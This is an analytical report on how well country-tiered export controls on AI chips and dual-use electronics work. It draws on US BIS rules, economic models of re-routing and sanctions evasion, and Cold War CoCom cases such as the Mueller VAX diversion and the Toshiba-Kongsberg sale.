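# How Well Country-Tiered Export Controls on Electronics and Chips Work: Re-routing, Smuggling and Worldwide Licensing

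## How country-tiered export controls work and where goods leak

Export controls are laws that let a government decide which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave its territory, and who may receive them. Many cover dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, such as processors, servers, machine tools and chipmaking equipment. Most buyers are ordinary companies, so a general ban would do a great deal of commercial damage. Governments instead sort destination countries into tiers. Exporters may ship freely to some countries, need a licence for others, and can expect to be refused a licence for the rest.

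This leaves a gap, because a server lawfully exported to a licence-free country can then be shipped to a barred one. Western governments have argued since the Cold War about how many goods reach barred buyers this way, how much that weakens the controls, and whether to require a licence for every destination, including allies. The argument has revived with the US controls on chips for artificial intelligence (AI). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs dual-use export controls, introduced them in October 2022.

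### One shipment, from maker to barred buyer

In a hypothetical case set in early 2024, a server maker in California builds 100 machines, each with eight H100 processors, then the leading AI chip from the American designer Nvidia. A distributor in Malaysia buys the machines and resells them to a local company that says it is fitting out a data centre. That company sells them to a trading firm in Hong Kong, which delivers them to a laboratory in mainland China.

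Before the machines leave California, the server maker has to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what it will be used for. The H100 is a controlled chip, but in early 2024 the chip rules did not require a licence for Malaysia, and the distributor is not on any blacklist, so the shipment needs no permission. The maker knows its distributor, but it knows only what the distributor chooses to tell it about the distributor's customer. The maker must also print the chips' control number on the commercial invoice. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the October chip rule, introduced this requirement so that companies abroad could recognise controlled items they received.

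The next step is the sale inside Malaysia. American rules still apply to the goods abroad, and even a transfer between two firms in the same foreign country can need a licence. This sale needs one only if the seller has "knowledge" that the machines are for a firm whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another embargoed country. Legally, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller may not ignore warning signs. BIS publishes a list of these "red flags", such as a mismatch between a product's normal use and the customer's stated use. A distributor that asks the right questions and gets a false but plausible answer has not broken the rules.

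The leg from Malaysia to Hong Kong is a re-export, which BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines as a shipment "from one foreign country to another foreign country". American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so this leg needs a licence, which BIS would almost certainly refuse. The Malaysian company knows the destination because it arranges the freight, but BIS does not. Exporters file shipment data with the American authorities when goods leave the United States, but nobody files for the onward leg, so BIS has to learn of it from a tip, a foreign government or an end-use check, in which officials visit a site to see whether the goods are where the exporter said they would be.

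Whether the first sale was lawful depends on what the server maker knew. Stanford's *Reexport* (2021), a university compliance guide, explains that goods passing through one country on the way to another count as exports to the final country. If the maker knew about the laboratory, it therefore exported to China without a licence. If it did not know, the offence begins later in the supply chain. Re-routing is any movement of goods to a barred buyer through a third country, and smuggling is re-routing that breaks the law. Leakage is everything that reaches barred buyers, legally or not.

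### Licences, end uses and end users

A licence requirement means exporters must get permission before shipping, and how restrictive it is depends on how officials judge applications. They grant licences by default under a "presumption of approval" and refuse them by default under a "presumption of denial". This review policy can change while the licence requirement stays in place. In January 2026, for example, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the policy for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions.

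Export controls can depend on a product's end use or recipient as well as its destination. An end-use control applies when the exporter knows that the buyer has a particular purpose, such as building a supercomputer in China. An end-user control applies to particular recipients, wherever they are. The best-known is the Entity List. Mondaq (2023), a legal news service, says it covers entities involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or at risk of becoming involved. Suppliers need a licence to deal with listed entities.

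BIS adds companies to the Entity List by name, which is laborious. To add two Chinese chip designers, Biren and Moore Threads, in October 2023, it had to name 13 companies. The Federal Register (2023) notice has separate entries for Moore Threads firms in Beijing, Chengdu and Shanghai. A new company under a new name stays off the list until BIS finds it. In September 2025, BIS issued a rule extending its end-user controls to affiliates of listed firms, but it then suspended the rule until 9 November 2026, according to a later notice in the Federal Register (2025).

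The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. It matters a great deal for chips, because the most advanced ones are made in Taiwanese factories that depend on American machines and design software. If the servers in the example had been made in Taiwan and never entered the United States, BIS could still have required a licence to deliver them to China. Since October 2023 the rule has also covered chips sent to any country if the buyer, end user or an intermediary is a firm headquartered in China.

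### The US country groups and the chip rules of 2022 and 2023

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, officially listed in its *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. Group D holds the countries of concern, and its numbered columns give the reason. D:1 stands for national security, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for countries under an American arms embargo. China is in all three of these columns. Groups A:5 and A:6 hold partner countries.

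The chip rule of October 2022 made little use of these groups. It required a licence for advanced AI chips bound for China and Macau, but not for any other destination. A year later BIS decided this was too narrow. The October 2023 rule cites reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres outside China, as well as diversion through third countries, "particularly those with AI commercial and research ties" to China. BIS therefore extended the licence requirement to all countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6, such as Israel.

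For the most powerful data-centre chips, the two rules worked as follows. Other sanctions, for instance on Russia and Iran, applied in addition.

| Destination | Rule of October 2022 | Rule of October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| China and Macau | Licence | Licence, presumption of denial |
| Other countries under a US arms embargo (D:5) | No licence | Licence, presumption of denial |
| Remaining countries in D:1 and D:4, such as Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and Kazakhstan | No licence | Licence, presumption of approval |
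| All others, such as Malaysia, Japan and Germany | No licence | No licence, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau |

The requirement grew from two destinations to more than forty. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) lists 47 as of January 2025, and roughly half of them fell under the presumption of approval. For that half, BIS wanted to monitor the trade rather than stop it. Its press release on the rule, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), gives "greater visibility for compliance monitoring and enforcement" as the benefit. An exporter that must apply for a licence has to name the end user before the goods leave, which is the information missing from the Malaysian sale.

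The country groups were poorly suited to preventing diversion. They reflect concerns about missiles, arms embargoes and general national security, and a country can raise none of these concerns while its traders pass on many chips. The list of 47 included Haiti and the Central African Republic but not Malaysia or Singapore. BIS added those two in November 2026, along with Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Group membership also changes. The United Arab Emirates was among the 47 in January 2025 but no longer appears in group D.

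### Which chips count: total processing performance

BIS measures how advanced a chip is by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation (the number of binary digits in each value). The most powerful version of the H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800 (990 × 16). It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the result is the same (1,980 × 8). Multiplying by the bit length lets BIS compare chips that use different number formats.

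Under the October 2023 rule, a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under the strictest control if its maker designed or marketed it for data centres. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. The 800 chips in the invented shipment have a combined TPP of about 12.7 million.

The 2022 rule had a second condition, a minimum speed for the links between chips. Nvidia responded with chips for China, such as the H800, whose slower links meant they needed no licence. BIS found that chips outside the first rule could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones, so it dropped the link-speed condition and added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of only 1,600 now falls under the strictest control if its density is 5.92 or more (the H100's is about 19). Without this limit, a buyer could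 have matched the computing power of controlled chips by using more small ones, each with a TPP below 4,800. Chips below 4,800 that are not for data centres stayed free of the control, and high-end gaming chips could go to China if BIS raised no objection within 25 days of being notified.

### Four ways a barred user gets the goods

In the example, the goods leak through re-export from an unlisted country. No one has to apply for a licence until the last leg, when the only party required to apply is the one that intends to evade the rule. Adding a country to the list closes one staging post but leaves the others open, so the effect depends on how easily traders can move to another unlisted country.

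False statements about the buyer work even where a licence is required. A front company can pose as a data-centre operator, supply a genuine address and sign a declaration that it will not resell. Requiring licences for more countries does not close this route, but it gives officials a chance to examine the buyer before shipment. How much this helps depends on how many applications they can check and how well. The two routes are often combined, since a front company can operate most easily in a country where no licence is required.

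A Chinese company could also buy through a subsidiary abroad. This was generally lawful until October 2023, because a branch in Singapore counted as a buyer in Singapore. The 2023 rule is based on where the buyer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, wherever the purchase is made. When BIS stopped enforcing a later set of chip rules in 2025, some exporters were unsure whether this provision still applied. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) describes BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 confirming that it did. A Chinese company can still buy through a subsidiary by hiding who owns it, but this again involves false statements.

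Remote use involves no movement of goods. A laboratory in China can rent servers in Malaysia and use them over the internet. BIS held in an advisory opinion in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power this way was not subject to its regulations, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The 2023 headquarters test covered a Chinese cloud company buying chips for its own data centre abroad, but not a Malaysian company that bought the same chips and rented them to Chinese customers. BIS waited until November 2026 to require a licence for chips that the exporter knows will go to a data centre providing Chinese customers with more than 12 million TPP, the capacity of about 760 H100s and slightly less than that of the invented shipment.

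### Three measures of effectiveness

"Do the controls work?" can mean at least three things, and evidence on one of them often says little about the others.

The most direct measure is how much arrives, in units, dollars or TPP. This amount needs a comparison, because a thousand smuggled servers may be a tiny share of the maker's exports but a large share of what the barred country has. Goods that arrived before a rule took effect also make the count less clear. BIS rejected a request for longer notice periods partly because, it argued, a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts for supercomputers and chip-making equipment.

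A control can also work by raising the buyer's costs on goods that still get through, an effect that a count of seizures would not show. Intermediaries take a margin, deliveries come late and in small lots, and the manufacturer will not honour a warranty or send an engineer. If the laboratory in the example has a fixed budget and pays 50% more per machine, it gets a third fewer machines.

The last measure, and usually the one governments care about, is what the buyer can do with the goods. CSET (2023), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the purpose of the October 2023 update as limiting China's use of large-scale AI. How much capability a leak provides depends on the product. A missile needs only a handful of processors, many of them cheap and common, so a small leak can keep a production line going. Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips working together in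 one place, so 800 H100s in a single hall are far more useful for training than 800 spread over fifty buyers. Capability also depends on whether the buyer has alternatives. A control may stop nearly every shipment and still change little if the buyer can make an adequate substitute at home, whereas a buyer with no alternative may feel the loss of even a modest part of its supply.

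## What economic models predict about re-routing

When a government bars sales to one country, its exports to nearby countries often rise, and so do those countries' exports to the barred one. Economic models predict some of this increase even if every trader obeys the law, so anyone using trade figures to measure leakage has to separate lawful trade from smuggling.

### Trade reallocation and evasion

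Suppose Germany sells 100 machine tools a year to Russia and then bans the trade. Turkish factories make a similar tool, which they have so far sold at home. Russian buyers now offer them a better price, so the factories send 60 tools to Russia, and their old Turkish customers buy 60 from Germany instead. German exports to Turkey have gone up by 60, and so have Turkish exports to Russia. The totals would be the same if a Turkish trader had bought 60 German tools and sent them on to Russia.

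Economists call the lawful version trade diversion, but export-control officials use "diversion" for the unlawful one, so trade reallocation is a clearer name. Reallocation weakens a control because the Russian buyer still gets a usable tool, but it is not leakage, because no German tool reached Russia. A worldwide licence requirement would do little about it, because German officials reviewing the 60 sales to Turkey would find real factories with a use for the tools and would approve them. To stop reallocation, Germany would have to persuade Turkey to join the ban. The US has had the same difficulty with chip-making equipment. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, found that American restrictions on sales to China led to higher equipment exports from the EU, Japan and Singapore.

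The origin of goods can reveal evasion. Customs forms usually record where a product was made as well as where it was shipped from, so a German-made tool arriving from Turkey points to re-export, while a Turkish-made one points to reallocation. If the records omit the origin, the intermediary country's production capacity is another clue. A country with no chip factories that starts exporting advanced processors must be re-exporting chips made elsewhere. Neither test is conclusive, since traders can falsify the origin, and a German tool may have left Germany lawfully before the ban.

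Without such detail, estimates mix the two effects. Funke and Wende (2025) calculate that extra imports from countries without sanctions offset about 45% of the fall in Russia's imports across broad categories of goods, and nearly 70% in the high-priority categories. These countries also went from supplying about 20 high-priority products to supplying over 30. The new product lines may be a sign of re-routing, but they would also appear if Chinese manufacturers entered markets that their Western rivals had left.

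### Testing for evasion: Hong Kong and Chinese tariffs

Another way to test for evasion is to look at which products are re-routed, since traders should evade a rule most where doing so is most profitable. Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei (2007) applied this test in *Outsourcing Tariff Evasion* to goods that reached mainland China through Hong Kong between 1996 and 2001. China charged the same tariff whatever route a product took, so the detour offered no legal saving, but middlemen in Hong Kong might know how to get goods across the border without paying the tariff.

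The model behind the test is a trader's decision about one shipment. If the shipment is worth V and the tariff rate is τ, evasion saves τV. It costs a fixed sum C, a fraction γ of the tariff saved, and a random amount η that varies from trader to trader. The trader evades when

η ≤ (1 − γ)τV − C.

As the tariff rises, more traders satisfy this condition, so a larger share of the product should travel through Hong Kong.

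Fisman and colleagues compared more than 4,500 product categories a year from 29 exporting countries. On average, 23% of exports to China went through Hong Kong, and each extra percentage point of tariff raised that share by 0.29 points. At the average tariff of 19%, evasion would account for 5.5 points, or about a quarter of the Hong Kong trade. This is probably a high estimate. When they followed the same products over time, which removes fixed differences between them, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.17 points, which would mean evasion accounts for only about 9% to 14% of the trade.

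The most persuasive check uses tariff exemptions. The link between the tariff and the Hong Kong share disappeared for products that almost always entered China tariff-free, since there was no tariff to evade. For products with few exemptions, the link was stronger than average, at 0.44 points. It also held for standardised goods, which don't need an expert middleman to judge their quality.

The same reasoning applies to export controls, where the gap between the ordinary price and what a barred buyer will pay takes the place of the tariff. However, the effect levelled off at high tariffs, possibly because traders with the most to gain smuggled the goods outright and left no record. An export ban gives traders a very strong motive to do the same, so trade records may be least complete for the goods that governments most want to track.

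### A worked example with three routes

The traders in the Hong Kong study could use only one indirect route, but a barred buyer usually has several, and a government has to choose which to close.

Suppose a buyer can afford 100 units at the ordinary price. Three routes are available, with premiums of 10%, 15% and 40% to cover freight, intermediaries' margins and the risk of seizure. The buyer takes the cheapest open route and gets 100/(1 + c) units, where c is that route's premium.

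| Routes closed | Premium paid | Units bought |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 90.9 |
| The 10% route | 15% | 87.0 |
| The 15% route | 10% | 90.9 |
| The 10% and 15% routes | 40% | 71.4 |

Closing the 10% route cuts the buyer's purchases by only about 4%, even though it ends all trade through that country and officials could cite the figures as a complete success. Closing the 15% route as well removes another 15.6 units, but closing it alone has no effect because nobody was using it. The effect of a closure depends on how much more the next cheapest route costs, and the volume of trade on the closed route is a poor guide to it. An assessment made after only the 10% route had closed would miss most of what the policy could achieve.

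A worldwide licence requirement closes every licence-free route at once, so officials do not have to chase the trade from country to country. The buyer can still smuggle goods out or apply for a licence through a front company, so the requirement helps only as far as it makes the cheaper of these options expensive. If that option carries a 40% premium, purchases fall to 71.4 units, the same as if the government had closed both cheap routes by name. If a front company can get a licence at a 12% premium, the buyer still gets 89.3 units, hardly fewer than before.

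### Changing the assumptions

The example assumes that a route can carry any amount. Suppose instead that the 10% route can carry only 30 units and the 15% route only 40. The buyer fills both, spends the rest of the budget on the 40% route and ends up with 85 units. Closing the 10% route reduces that to 78.6. Closing only the 15% route, which made no difference before, reduces it to 77.9. When the cheap routes are full, closing almost any route reduces what the buyer gets, because the displaced trade has to move to the most expensive route in use.

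Real trade looks more like this version. The ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, traced European goods with military uses that reached Russia indirectly. It found that 36% went through Turkey, 23% through China, 16% through Hong Kong and 10% through the United Arab Emirates, as reported by Eunews (2026). If one route had been cheapest for every product and had unlimited capacity, all the goods would have gone through a single country. The trade may have spread out because capacity is limited, or because the cheapest route differs from product to product.

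Route costs also change over time. A busy route becomes more expensive as it attracts attention, while a new one becomes cheaper as traders learn the business and find reliable partners. If practice brings the 40% route down to 20%, the buyer in the example recovers from 71.4 units to 83.3. Evaders can also invest in capacity. After Western governments capped the price of Russian oil carried with Western shipping services, Russia assembled a "shadow fleet" of tankers that did not use those services. *The Dynamics of Evasion* (Cardoso, Salant and Daubanes, 2025) models the growth of this fleet. In the model, every sanction reduces Russia's profits, but tighter price ceilings and tighter enforcement reduce them less than looser ones do. This result concerns a seller of oil and may not apply to a buyer of chips, but it shows that a model can mislead if it holds the means of evasion fixed.

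The last assumption is a single buyer with a fixed budget. A missile factory that needs 50 processors will pay the extra 40% to get them. A government can also raise the budget from 100 to 140, which buys the original 100 units even by the most expensive route. When there are many buyers, those with good connections keep using the cheap routes, while others pay more or give up. If the cheap routes have limited capacity, buyers bid against each other for it, and the traders who control it collect the extra money.

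A domestic substitute also changes the result. Suppose the buyer can get equivalent goods at home for 30% more than the ordinary import price. Once the two cheap routes have closed, the buyer stops importing and leakage falls to zero, but the buyer still has the equivalent of 76.9 units.

### A full model of sanctions on Russia

To quantify these effects, economists need a model in which many countries trade at once and prices adjust everywhere. *Escaping Protectionism*, by Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner jointly with David Torun, builds one for Western export controls on Russia. Traders in the model can re-export goods through third countries when it is profitable, and the model separates this illicit trade from lawful reallocation. The paper compares what happened with two hypothetical cases, one with perfect enforcement and no re-exporting, and the other with no attempt to hinder evasion.

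A 2026 version of *Evading Sanctions*, by Scheckenhofer, Teti and colleagues, examines the EU's export bans using Russian customs records of individual transactions. It finds that at least 26% of pre-war EU exports of the banned products still reached Russia through third countries. It also estimates that Russia's real income loss was 78% of what it would have been under perfect enforcement. With unhindered evasion, where traders pay only the extra trade cost of the detour, that figure would have been 45%.

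The detour was fairly cheap, so geography and freight rates alone would have preserved only 45 percent of the bans' effect. Further obstacles, which the economists credit to the sanctioning countries, raised that to 78 percent. This difference is the most useful result for judging export controls. A control can therefore leak a quarter of the old trade and still keep more than three-quarters of its economic effect.

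In another experiment with the model, Scheckenhofer and colleagues closed five transshipment hubs. Russia's imports fell by a further 10 percentage points and its losses grew by 22%. Measured from the actual loss of 78, this would bring the total to about 95, close to the loss under perfect enforcement. The result goes against the common view that trade moves to the next country when one closes. In the three-route example, the five hubs correspond to the cheap routes, and the next route is much more expensive. How much more expensive is hard to know, because few traders have used the alternatives yet. The economists found that pre-war trade costs predict fairly well which countries become hubs, but understate the cost of evasion. If traders became better at using new hubs, the benefit of closing the old ones would shrink.

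In the model, the average cost of trade from the EU to Russia also rises by about 27%, far less than it would under a watertight ban. In models of this type, economists usually work backwards from the fall in trade to the cost increase that would explain it, so the 27% should not be read as a mark-up on an invoice. The estimate depends on how readily they assume buyers switch suppliers. As a rough illustration, if each 1% of extra cost reduces purchases by about 5.6%, a 27% increase leaves 26% of the trade. If buyers are less flexible and the reduction is only 4%, the cost increase must be about 40% to leave the same 26%. A laboratory that can find no good substitute for an Nvidia chip is less flexible than the average Russian importer, so the 27% should not be applied to AI chips.

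The estimated increase was smaller for military goods, at 19%, even though these were the goods the EU most wanted to stop. *The Effectiveness of EU Export Bans on Military Goods* (Scheckenhofer, Teti and colleagues, 2026) attributes the weak results of 2022 and 2023 to gaps in the sanctions. The EU closed the gaps, and stronger enforcement and political pressure on intermediary countries followed in early 2024. Exports then fell to 8% of their pre-war level, so a government can make a route much more expensive without closing it.

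One way to apply such pressure is a secondary export ban, which restricts sales to third countries or firms that pass goods on. Funke and Wende (2025), in *The limited effectiveness of sanctions on Russia*, included these bans in their trade model, along with re-exports and "ghost trade", in which goods declared for a third country never arrive there. They conclude that targeted secondary bans reduce Russia's imports of critical technology. An intermediary that risks losing its own supplies will charge a higher premium for its route.

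### What models cannot settle

All these estimates rely on recorded trade. Russian customs officers had no reason to conceal the arrival of a German machine that Russia wanted, so Russian records are unusually informative about evasion of Western rules. Smuggled AI chips are harder to trace. A server that enters China under a false description, or in a traveller's luggage, may not be recorded as a controlled item in any country's figures. If it isn't, a model fitted to those figures will overstate how well the control works.

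National income is also a poor guide to how many missiles Russia can build. The processors in them are such a tiny part of the economy that the results of an economy-wide model would barely change if all of them reached Russia despite the controls.

Economists can use a model to calculate the effects of a new licence requirement that raises the cost of evasion to 12% or to 40%, but the model cannot establish in advance how high the cost will go. They have to get that number from evidence on how licensing works in practice.

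## Cold War records: licensing trade with allies and diversion through neutral countries

The longest record of how export licensing works comes from the Cold War. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), based in Paris. American companies also needed a licence to sell much of their high technology to the allies, which makes this the closest historical case to a worldwide licence requirement.

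### CoCom and its tools against re-routing

CoCom rested on an informal understanding rather than a treaty, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*. In the mid-1980s its members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. They kept common lists of arms, nuclear goods and dual-use goods. All members had to agree before any of them could sell the most advanced items to the Soviet bloc, while each government decided alone on the least advanced.

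Those rules dealt with direct sales. To prevent diversion through third countries, members relied on paperwork from the importer's government. The importer first obtained a certificate in which its government took responsibility for preventing re-export to the bloc, and the exporter attached this import certificate to its licence application. After the goods arrived, the importing country could issue a delivery verification to confirm that they had entered. If such a system had covered the Malaysian server sale described earlier, the Malaysian government would have had to vouch for the buyer before the machines left California. But neither document covers what happens to the goods after they clear customs, so the system depends on how closely the importing government monitors its own traders.

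Many governments did not watch closely, and CoCom members often did not ask them to. In 1987 the National Academies, which advise the American government on science and engineering, published a panel's study of the system, *Balancing the National Interest*. The study found that members jointly requested these documents from only a handful of non-member countries, and that few members checked on end users elsewhere in the West. The panel called the monitoring of exports to third countries the system's "weakest link".

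A CoCom subcommittee had sorted about 20 of these countries by their attitude and controls. Sweden, Switzerland and Austria were neutral but applied some controls. South Africa shared CoCom's aims but lacked adequate controls, while Singapore, Malaysia and India applied few or none.

Under section 5(k) of the Export Administration Act, as Congress amended it in 1985, the United States offered countries outside CoCom the same fast licensing as members if they adopted comparable controls. For most applications, the licence took effect automatically unless American officials rejected the application within 15 working days, or 30 if they asked for more time.

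No agreement signed by 1987 came close to meeting the full American criteria. The European neutrals agreed to control selected goods imported from CoCom countries, but usually not the equivalent goods they made themselves. Austria, for example, restricted its own products only to prevent shortages or price swings, which left room for trade to shift lawfully through Austrian factories.

### Licences for sales to friendly countries

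Canada was the only country to which American companies could send most controlled goods without a licence. Exporters could ship less sensitive items to other allies under a "general licence", a standing permission that required no application. They had to apply for a "validated licence" to ship the rest. Large exporters could avoid applying for each sale by obtaining a distribution licence, which allowed two years of unlimited shipments to approved foreign distributors and customers. The National Academies panel estimated that $62 billion of exports left under individual and distribution licences in 1985, about 40% of all American exports of manufactured goods.

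Applications for individual licences rose from 71,369 in the 1981 financial year to 122,606 in 1985, and about 90% were for non-communist countries. Officials refused very few. *Administration of U.S. Export Licensing Should Be Consolidated To Be More Responsive* (1978), by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reported that the Commerce Department issued 50,737 licences in 1977 and denied 348 applications, a refusal rate of about 0.7%. This includes applications to sell to communist countries, so the rate for allies was probably lower.

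A low refusal rate could mean that nearly all buyers were honest, that dishonest buyers did not dare to apply, or that officials seldom looked hard enough to find a reason to refuse. GAO's *Export Control Regulation Could Be Reduced Without Affecting National Security* (1982) provides direct evidence for the last explanation, reporting that officials carefully examined fewer than one application in 17.

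The Academy panel's consultants later analysed 1,618 processed applications from the licence files. A third were for items so unimportant that any CoCom government could have approved them for the Soviet bloc without asking the others. Only about 13% were for the most sensitive items. Applications for Western destinations took about as long to process whether or not the goods were sensitive. Enforcement was no better targeted. An American customs officer stationed abroad told the panel, "We spend most of our time chasing after PCs."

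In January 1985 President Reagan gave the Defense Department a say over sales of selected products to 15 Western countries where diversion seemed most likely. GAO's *Export Licensing* (1986) examined applications from the first twelve days of April 1985. Commerce approved 39 of the applications that Defense wanted to deny, or 65%. Defense had based its objections on general information, and Commerce agreed to a refusal only when Defense supplied specific facts about the case. Commerce told GAO that the findings cast doubt on the need for Defense's review. Defense did not dispute GAO's analysis of the applications but had reservations about what it could establish.

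The disagreement shows a limit of licensing that more staff would not remove. An official may have good reason to suspect that some buyers in a country are fronts without knowing whether a particular buyer is one. Refusing licenses on general suspicion would block many honest sales, but approving them whenever there is no specific evidence against the buyer lets through any front company with a clean record. Commerce and Defense later agreed far more often, on 90% of the 10,380 licensing actions counted in GAO's *Export Controls* (1989), but their agreement does not show that either was right about the buyers.

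Testing that would have required officials to track the licensed goods, but their records were too poor. Commerce did not even check how much of the licensed value exporters shipped.

### The VAX computers, 1983

Richard Mueller, a West German trader, supplied the Soviet bloc from the early 1970s. According to the Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), he at one time had more than 75 firms in six Western countries and met his Soviet customers in Moscow to avoid notice. Between 1978 and 1983 he delivered computers and chip-making equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars.

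His best-known operation involved seven VAX computers, powerful minicomputers made by the American company Digital Equipment Corporation. Soviet engineers wanted them for designing microchips. Mueller's dummy firms in South Africa and West Germany bought the machines and related equipment in the United States. In November 1983 a Swedish freighter, the *Elgaren*, carried containers of the equipment from South Africa to northern Europe. West German customs officers, warned by the American authorities, seized some of the containers in Hamburg, and Swedish officers seized more when the ship reached Helsingborg. The two governments recovered much but not all of the equipment.

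American exporters needed a licence to send such a computer to South Africa or West Germany, whereas Malaysia in early 2024 was a licence-free destination. Mueller got round the requirement by using false buyers. Customs officers stopped the shipment, including a group in a neutral country outside CoCom.

The case can support opposite conclusions about how well the controls worked. The National Academies panel took it as a sign of the "elaborate, unpredictable, and presumably costly lengths" to which Soviet buyers had to go. A front company in South Africa and a voyage of several thousand miles must have cost a good deal more than ordering from the manufacturer. However, Mueller had been in business for a decade by then, and one interception does not show what share of his shipments got through.

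### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The most notorious breach of CoCom's rules was a direct sale to the Soviet Union, not a diversion through a third country. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group Toshiba, agreed to sell four large milling machines for shaping ship propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computerised controllers. The machines could move their cutting heads along nine axes, and CoCom's rules barred sales to the Soviet Union of machines that controlled more than two at once. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler model, and Kongsberg similarly misdescribed its controllers to the Norwegian authorities. The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad in 1982 and 1983.

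An employee of a Japanese trading company that had helped arrange the deal wrote to CoCom about it in late 1985. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. They reopened the case only in 1987, under American pressure and after Norway had begun its own investigation. A Japanese court gave two managers suspended sentences, the chairman and the president of the parent company resigned, and Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years.

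American officials said the machines let the Soviet navy make smoother propellers and so build quieter submarines. A 1988 Pentagon study again listed submarine technology among the things the Soviet Union had obtained "through surreptitious and illegal means", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Closing Arms Technology Gap, U.S. Says*. It is uncertain how much the four machines contributed, because Soviet submarines had started to become quieter before the machines arrived, and the Soviet navy had also learned from an American spy, John Walker, how easily the US Navy could track its submarines. Even so, the machines fit the Academy panel's description of "keystone equipment", manufacturing hardware that gives the buyer a large advantage even if only a few pieces get through.

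An American licence requirement for sales to Japan and Norway would not have prevented this sale, since the machines and controllers were Japanese and Norwegian products. Import certificates would not have prevented it either, because the sellers did not hide that the goods were going to the Soviet Union. They lied about the product, and their own governments believed them. Months before the scandal broke, the Academy panel had contrasted Japan's quick and predictable licensing with the slower American system.

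### What the Soviet documents recorded

Evidence on the scale of the leakage comes mainly from the Soviet side. In 1981 French intelligence obtained thousands of pages from a KGB officer whom it code-named Farewell. The pages described how the Soviet Union planned, paid for and assessed its collection of Western technology. The Defense Department's 1985 white paper drew on material of this kind. It named no author, but the CIA seems to have written it. Robert Gates, then the agency's deputy director for intelligence, enclosed a copy with his *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* and remarked that the recipient "may find the graphics and style familiar".

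The white paper describes two Soviet programmes. One, under the Military Industrial Commission, sought single examples of Western equipment, and technical documents, for Soviet designers to study or copy. By the early 1980s, twelve industrial ministries were submitting more than 3,500 requests a year, which the commission divided among the intelligence services and other collectors. The collectors met about a third of the requests each year. By the Soviet Union's own count, the programme benefited more than 5,000 military research projects a year.

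The other programme bought equipment in bulk for production lines, largely through traders such as Mueller. The Department of Defense identified over 300 firms in more than 30 countries that took part in diversion. It said that more than 2,500 pieces of Western chip-making equipment had helped cut the West's lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years.

Soviet officials wrote these records for their superiors and had no reason to mislead the West, but they had reasons to impress Moscow. The white paper acknowledges that Soviet managers generally inflated the savings from foreign technology. Some of its totals also cover more than leakage. The 2,500 pieces include equipment that the West did not control at the time, and about 90% of the documents collected were unclassified. Theft by spies, which export licensing can't prevent, accounted for much of the rest.

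About 70% of the Western items that the Soviet Union sought and obtained were under some form of export control. This figure is the controlled share of successful purchases, not the failure rate of the controls, because it leaves out failed attempts. Suppose that Soviet buyers would obtain 70 controlled and 30 uncontrolled items without enforcement. If enforcement stopped half of the controlled purchases, they would obtain 35 controlled and 30 uncontrolled items, and the controlled share would still be 54%. Adding goods to the control list would push the share back up even if fewer goods leaked. The share was the same in 1981–85 as in the previous five years, when controls were looser, which is compatible with either success or failure.

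The proportion of requests met is a little more informative. Two-thirds went unmet, and the white paper infers from this that Western export controls, counterintelligence and industrial security had some effect. It cannot separate their effects. The unmet requests also stayed on the list for another attempt.

Prices are a better measure of the controls' effect. Intelligence sources told the National Academies panel that the Soviet Union paid at least twice the market price for goods it obtained illegally. That would at least halve what a fixed budget could buy, but the Soviet budget was far from fixed. The Military Industrial Commission alone set aside about half a billion roubles a year, which the white paper equates to $1.4 billion. The panel concluded that controls made acquisition slower and more expensive but rarely stopped it altogether.

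The panel was also less alarmed than the Defense Department about the results. It put the Soviet Union five to ten years behind the West in most dual-use technology and saw no sign that the gap was closing. It thought that copying was generally unproductive for items such as dense microchips, and that a country that depended on copies would tend to end up with outdated designs.

### The argument over freeing trade among allies

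None of these figures separately measures the effect of licensing sales to allies. According to the white paper, most diversions took place in Europe and the use of Asia was growing, but the paper does not separate allied countries from neutral ones. The Academy panel therefore had to base its argument on how the system operated.

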